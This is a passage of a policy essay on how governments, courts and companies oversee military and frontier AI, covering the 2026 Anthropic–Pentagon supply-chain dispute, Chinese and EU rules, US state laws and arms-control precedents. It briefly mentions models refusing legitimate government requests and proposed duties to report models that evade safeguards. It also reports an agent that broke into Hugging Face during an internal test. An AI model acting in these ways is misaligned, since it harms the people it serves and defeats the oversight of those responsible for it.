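- disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions
- confirm at least every 90 days that this information is accurate and complete
- report a security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours
- report serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material

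The Senate bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write the regulations. These duties would bind the companies and cover development as well as military use, so a national security connection would not always free a developer from rules. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, which is also the customer, and the public might never read them. The bill would also restrain the Pentagon much less than it would the companies.

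If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The annual defence authorisation act is a more promising route because Congress passes one every year. Lawmakers were apparently still negotiating the fiscal 2027 act in late November. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted then that a separate reform, on the military's right to repair its equipment, would reach the final text, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House*. The limits on military AI that a Senate panel approved in the summer were therefore still proposals.

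The new Congress may investigate more aggressively. Democrats have made government contracts a priority, especially Pentagon money going to companies linked to Trump's family, and have already told officials to preserve documents. Will Scharf, the president's counsel, replied that they were not yet in the majority and couldn't compel anyone, but they will have the majority and that power in January. An inquiry into contracts could well reach AI companies, but the announced targets concern possible corruption more than AI safety, and a committee can investigate corruption without learning much about safety.

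### Britain and China

In Britain, parliamentary committees have examined military AI in public. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems questioned ministers, officers and outside experts, and published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The government had to reply in writing but didn't have to accept the committee's advice. In a January 2025 report, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the Ministry of Defence to adopt AI faster, so legislators who oversee a programme don't always want to slow it down.

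The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material about the intelligence agencies. It publishes reports, but the prime minister can keep parts of them from publication. The committee normally can't investigate operations that are still under way, so, like its American counterparts, it has difficulty checking a secret system while agencies are using it.

China has no body independent of the Communist Party that reports publicly on military or intelligence AI. The armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, which has its own auditors and discipline inspectors, and they can be severe. In 2023 the military's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement since 2017, and in 2024 the Party expelled two former defence ministers for bribery. Chinese leaders evidently want to know whether officers steal from weapons programmes,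 and they may be just as strict about whether an AI system works. Outsiders can't tell, because the inspectors report to the leadership and Chinese citizens see only the cases the leadership chooses to announce.

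## Whether companies and courts can refuse the state: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Ashley Deeks hoped that AI companies could restrain the military by refusing certain uses of their models. Anthropic tried this in early 2026. The Trump administration responded by barring the company from federal work, and two federal courts then disagreed about whether the administration could do so.

### How the dispute unfolded

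American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the public one. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both limits in place, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance. Most of this chronology comes from Judge Rita Lin's account of the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

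In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

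Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, exchanged polite emails for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The public argument was sharper. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

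The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

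The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began cutting off Claude.

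The formal documents followed on 3 March, but the talks hadn't quite ended. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes with different tests

Hegseth used two laws, and Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

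| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
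| Ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse to choose targets on its own, and tells the army it has done so. The first law doesn't cover this, because the company isn't an adversary secretly subverting anything. But the company has deliberately changed what its product will do, and if motive is irrelevant, a court can call that manipulation under the second law.

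Judge Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his letters to six committees contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

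Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that § 4713 is about what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. He pointed to tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". The majority also accepted that a clean break from Claude was better than slowly reviewing every system that used it.

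Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" limit its meaning. Just as a rule against "punching, kicking or otherwise touching" another player wouldn't normally forbid a handshake, a law against sabotage and malicious functions shouldn't cover a safety restriction that the supplier openly declares. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

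The majority's reading could reach ordinary business practices. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, as National Law Review points out, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. A government is unlikely to designate every such company, but it could designate the ones it dislikes.

### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

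The different wording of the statutes explains why one court blocked a designation and the other left one in place, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech, since the same First Amendment applies in both cases.

To prove retaliation in the California court, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win if it proved that it would have done the same without the speech. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the speech was protected and that the designation was harmful, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation.

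The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon had kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the new factor was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing talks. She saw a private negotiation that might well have succeeded alongside a public punishment for criticism. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for about two years without worrying anyone. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If so, signing the contract wouldn't have removed the danger, and the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation. The government had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, which governments don't usually do to a company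 they suspect of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit's reading is hardest to reconcile with Michael's own memo, which says that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". For Lin's reading, the hardest evidence is the years of tolerated campaigning. Anthropic refused the term and explained its refusal in public at almost the same time, so a judge who defers more to the executive can easily separate the refusal from the public explanation differently. The D.C. Circuit had shown such deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

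Neither dispute was clearly over by late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

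In California, the government appealed in April against Lin's preliminary order, which blocked its measures from March. Both sides then asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lin's final ruling in August made the block permanent, and the government had taken no further step by 12 October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't enforce the wider boycott.

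### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question his defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden missions, commanders would have to know which model each system used before giving an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts may review national security decisions and that companies may criticise the government, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

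Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had made this problem concrete in December 2025 by telling officials that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive also questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. A Lawfare article found serious legal faults in the designation but acknowledged that the government had some reason to worry about Claude's reliability.

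Anthropic has more control over Claude Gov before it is deployed than after. Once the model is running on a military network, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, so the two limits are then only promises in a contract. But Anthropic decides how to train the next version, and a refusal learned in training works without further action by the company. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests, a problem Anthropic helped fix. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch common refusals but might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

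Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly technical. Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. A company can refuse a use on those grounds without seeking control over the military, just as an engine manufacturer can refuse to supply an aircraft it considers unsafe.

Anthropic argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, there are only weak limits on the data that agencies buy from brokers. "All lawful uses" is also a weak promise when the customer writes some of the rules, as the Pentagon does with its directive on autonomous weapons.

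One reply is that Congress should fix outdated laws, and that a company which fills the gap itself is making public policy without a mandate. That is a good reason not to give suppliers power over military operations, but a much weaker reason to force a supplier to sell. Either side can refuse the other's terms. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin also took it as undisputed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and the lawsuits were about what else it could do to a supplier that refused its terms.

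### What rivals accepted, and how the Pentagon replaced Claude

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. His January order covered every contract for AI services, so the eight companies that agreed in May to put AI on classified networks presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form.

OpenAI has said the most about its terms. It announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. The company says the contract permits use for all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, it said the two sides had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems, and claimed this gave more protection than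 earlier classified agreements, including Anthropic's.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons sound similar, but Anthropic's would have applied even if the law allowed the use. OpenAI's limit follows law and policy, so it could shrink if the Pentagon loosened its directive. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, and he later apologised for it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. Outsiders can't settle the argument because they have only published excerpts of the contracts and can't see how the safety systems behave on a classified network.

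The Pentagon did not replace Claude immediately after ordering its removal. On 5 March its chief information officer gave units 180 days to remove it. In July a government lawyer told Judge Lin that the work would finish on 30 September, according to FedScoop's *Record 'has gotten worse for the government' in Anthropic dispute, judge says*. Meanwhile, the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, CNBC reported.

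Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for other uses. News reports that Lin cited in August said the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws. So parts of the government wanted the company's newest technology while the Pentagon called it a danger. Anthropic's refusal thus did little to stop the military from using AI.

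### Google's earlier withdrawal from Project Maven

Google had refused military work before, under pressure from its own staff. In 2017 it began helping with the Pentagon's target-finding system, Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

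The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. By the end of that year Google was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon.

Google lost little by withdrawing in 2018, because the contract was small and the government didn't try to drive away its other customers. In 2026 the government did try to drive away Anthropic's. Employees of OpenAI and Google still filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity, and warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. But their employers continued to supply the Pentagon. Employees have the most power when their company can't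 easily replace them and can afford to lose the contract, though even then they can change only that company's decision.

### A company's veto is not public oversight

Neither Google's staff nor Anthropic's executives answer to voters. A company can impose a limit that most citizens would reject, or drop one they would support when its leaders change or a competitor offers better terms. If the contract is secret, citizens may never learn about either.

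The lawsuits made some public oversight possible. The government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket, including the negotiators' emails and Michael's four-page memo, so citizens could read which limits the Pentagon had rejected and how it had chosen Anthropic's punishment. A judge then ruled that senior officials had broken the law. Much of this would probably have stayed private if Anthropic had quietly signed or left. The case is solid evidence against a strong version of the secrecy premise, but the oversight depended on a company that was willing and rich enough to sue.

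The courts did much less to regulate military AI. Neither court decided whether mass surveillance with a language model would be legal, or when an autonomous weapon may kill. Lin's ruling protects a supplier from unlawful punishment, but the Pentagon may still turn to another company's model for the uses Anthropic refused, as long as other laws allow them. The exemption premise therefore still mostly holds for military use, even though one court rejected a national security argument.

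Hegseth's insistence that no vendor would hold "any veto power" fits the idea that leaders reject limits they can avoid. But an official could reject a limit set by a private company and still accept one set by Congress. The attempt to punish Anthropic is stronger evidence about motive, because the Pentagon could have protected its operations by changing suppliers. Lin found that the extra measures served to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that officials acted to keep unreliable software out of weapons during a war.

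The dispute also tests whether a government can shape frontier AI as a customer. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The Conflict Between the Pentagon and the Company That Develops Claude") reports that it raised $81.3 billion in November by selling shares to the public. That is about 400 times the most it could have earned from its 2025 Pentagon agreement. Losing one military customer clearly didn't cripple the company. But Lin had blocked the wider boycott after a month, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared if every military contractor had been forced to leave.

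The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to treat a refusal that a developer trains into its model as a security risk. This gives suppliers that want military contracts a reason to train fewer refusals into the versions they sell to the government. They could leave their public models unchanged, but a developer that finds two versions expensive to maintain might reduce refusals in both.

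## When leaders regulate AI, and why

Although a company can refuse a government's terms, only a government can write rules that bind every company. The argument that the pursuit of power leaves AI unregulated therefore assumes that a leader who wants power will leave private developers alone. This is doubtful, because such a leader can also have selfish reasons to regulate.

### How rules can serve a leader

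A rich company with a very capable model could become a rival to the government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded the Chinese technology group Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares in what would have been the world's largest stock market launch. In 2021 China's competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. The financial regulators had ordinary reasons to worry about Ant's lending, but other company heads also learned that public criticism could hurt their businesses.

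Leaders may also want to control what citizens read. A chatbot that answers millions of political questions has some of the influence of a newspaper, so a government that censors newspapers will probably want to censor chatbots. Elected governments care about content too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what the White House considers ideological bias. The order covers only what agencies buy, but it could also affect the models the public uses, because a company may prefer to train one model for everyone.

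Leaders who face elections can win votes by protecting the public from a technology it fears. The main reason not to regulate is that rules might slow the country's own companies while a rival catches up.

A power-seeking leader is therefore likely to favor rules that give the government information and control, delay developers little and exempt the government's own AI. The pursuit of power is a weaker explanation for rules that bind the leader's own agencies, or that slow national companies despite foreign competition.

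### China's rules for public chatbots

Under China's measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests, and the first group of risks it lists is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, which cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

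The regulators also worried about slowing companies down. Their April 2023 draft required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. In the final version, three months later, the regulators asked companies to take effective steps to improve the data.

China's measures fit the prediction closely. They strengthen the Party's control over what people read, and they don't restrict the state's own AI because they cover only services offered to the public. They also serve to protect privacy and children.

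### The European Union's power to fine

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also applies to governments, although it exempts military and national security uses. It bans social scoring by public bodies as well as companies. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or independent authority. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its own public bodies, so enforcement may be weaker against a government than against a company.

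European leaders give up less than American ones when they regulate frontier AI, because most of the companies affected are foreign. Some of them hesitated when they had national companies to protect. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models behind AI products. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, developed such models. The binding rules survived, partly because the European Parliament insisted on them. A leader who had the same worries and could decide alone might have dropped them.

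### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump chose to seek promises from AI companies rather than impose binding rules. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with him. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as intended, Hindustan Times reported. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

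Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

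The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The charter calls for dealing with threats while preventing overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

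The Force still expects companies to cooperate. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. A senior official at the Pentagon, which buys these models, would therefore receive information that the public might never see.

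A power-seeking leader might choose this combination of information for the government and few binding limits, but there are simpler explanations. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a leader who doesn't believe in a danger has no reason to regulate it. He also sees the industry as essential for global competition and the stock market, according to the Associated Press.

Trump's chip policy fits the pursuit of national power less well. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A president who cared above all about power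 over China would have had good reason to refuse, so lobbying and sales explain the decision better.

### State laws, and the attempt to stop them

The White House has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

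In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced the Act in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that, according to the privacy group EPIC, the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

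The White House also opposed a bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A White House office called this "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the state's Senate leader. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

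Other states did pass binding laws. Governors don't negotiate with China or command the country's armed forces, so they have less reason to fear that a rule will help a foreign rival, though they may fear that companies will leave. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters, vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes in some cases. A year later he signed a milder law. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must normally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

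New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has passed binding AI legislation too. A state can't regulate how the Pentagon or the CIA uses AI, because federal law takes priority over state law.

| Measure | Binds private developers | Reaches the government's own AI | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Yes, if they serve the public | No | Regulators |
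| EU AI Act | Yes | Civilian uses only | Regulators; the public gets a summary of the training data |
| White House accord | No | No | Auditors and the companies |
| Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system | Not through any new rule so far | No | The executive branch |
| California and New York frontier laws | Yes, the largest ones | No | State officials; the public can read the safety plans |

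Only the EU's law clearly restricts governments' own use of AI. The state laws do little to help a governor control information, because anyone can read the companies' safety plans. They are more consistent with seeking votes or sincerely wanting to protect people, but no one can tell from a law's text which of these motives led a governor to sign it.

### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. They will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues.

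*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the same 56% as voters who cared about "AI and data centers". The figure doesn't separate people who fear higher electricity bills from those who fear dangerous models.

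In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS's exit poll also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby, but those who did still mostly voted Republican. Other issues therefore mattered more to many of them.

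Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that an investment analyst told Reuters the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. CBS News (2026) concluded the opposite because its exit polls found deep discontent with prices and with Trump's policies. CBS's reading has more support, since voters were more concerned about the economy than about data centres.

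According to one count, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and passed all but one. But 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and some only required approval or changed zoning rules, as Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out. In a September AP-NORC poll, which bears more directly on frontier models, 64% of Americans said that AI had developed "too fast".

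Fear of losing votes changed some politicians' positions on AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, although an advocacy group found that it was still issuing some. He lost to a Democrat who said the pause was "in name only". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Industry money therefore doesn't guarantee that leaders can ignore voters.

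### Why a new majority may not produce a law

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

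Republicans sometimes cooperate with Democrats. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. Rules for frontier models are harder to agree on. Lawmakers disagree about whether federal law should override state law (preemption). Some incoming Democratic committee leaders also lobbied against a special House committee on AI, to protect their own committees' powers.

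The main House bill changed repeatedly because of its preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state AI rules for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers objected. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the Act would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas.

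After the election, the Democrats had more leverage. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would override only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Obernolte said House Republicans hoped an AI bill from the summer would pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, when any unpassed bill expires, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The bill would put a centre for AI standards in the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Vedomosti describes the push to pass it as an attempt to lock in weak regulation before Democrats take over. In early December there was still no consensus on the main ideas for a federal law, according to Associated Press.

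Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, also wanted a law before January. His AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

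Limits on chip exports probably had better prospects. Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both supported adding them to the annual defence bill. Such limits reduce Nvidia's sales but don't slow American developers, so they are easier for anyone worried about China to support.

### Why rival leaders sometimes accept limits

An agreement between rival countries might remove the fear that the other will race ahead, which a national law can't do. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but in principle it would let one government tell the other that an AI agent had escaped control before the other mistook the agent's actions for an attack.

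American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had said publicly that it wanted to let a machine make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing, and much less than they would by limiting AI training.

Leaders have accepted limits that required large sacrifices in the past. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 their countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American. Inspectors could count missiles and watch the gates of a factory on each side. Both leaders also had selfish reasons to sign. American missiles in West Germany could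 reach Soviet territory within minutes, and the arms race was straining the Soviet economy. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

An earlier attempt to control nuclear technology itself had failed. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to giving up its veto over punishments for violations. The United States was the only country with the bomb, so a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. Stalin was already building a bomb, which Soviet scientists tested in 1949.

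In 1946 the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, and neither trusted the other enough to go first. By 1987 both had the weapons they agreed to cut and could verify the cuts, and each kept thousands of other nuclear warheads in case the other cheated. AI today resembles 1987 in that American and Chinese models are close in ability. But inspectors can't count models as they count missiles, and a government that cheated could copy a model in secret. Rival leaders are therefore more likely to agree to warn each other about incidents than to cap training, unless an accident frightens them both or inspectors find a reliable way to check what data centres do.

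The 1987 treaty is still evidence that leaders sometimes accept limits they could avoid. Both leaders signed because they expected the treaty to make them safer, so it doesn't show that they had stopped wanting power.

### Whether these rules leave leaders free

Rules for companies and citizens don't necessarily restrain leaders, and may even strengthen them. They don't restrain leaders in China, where the Party writes the rules for chatbots and no independent court can apply them to the Party. In the United States, none of the main bills on frontier developers targets military use of AI. The EU is a partial exception, because its law binds police and other civilian agencies.

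The reply is weaker on development, because a rule for private companies covers most frontier training even if it doesn't mention the military. This would change if a government trained its own models. Lieu's bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator had earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. A secret government model with no customers would fall outside the bill, however powerful it was. The bill would also miss some dangers in private laboratories, such as the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which came from an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

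New rules can also give leaders a way to threaten or punish particular companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could use this power to prevent a disaster, but could also use it to threaten a company that had criticised the president. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes such threats a realistic concern. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the secretary to publish the reasons for an order and letting a court review it quickly.
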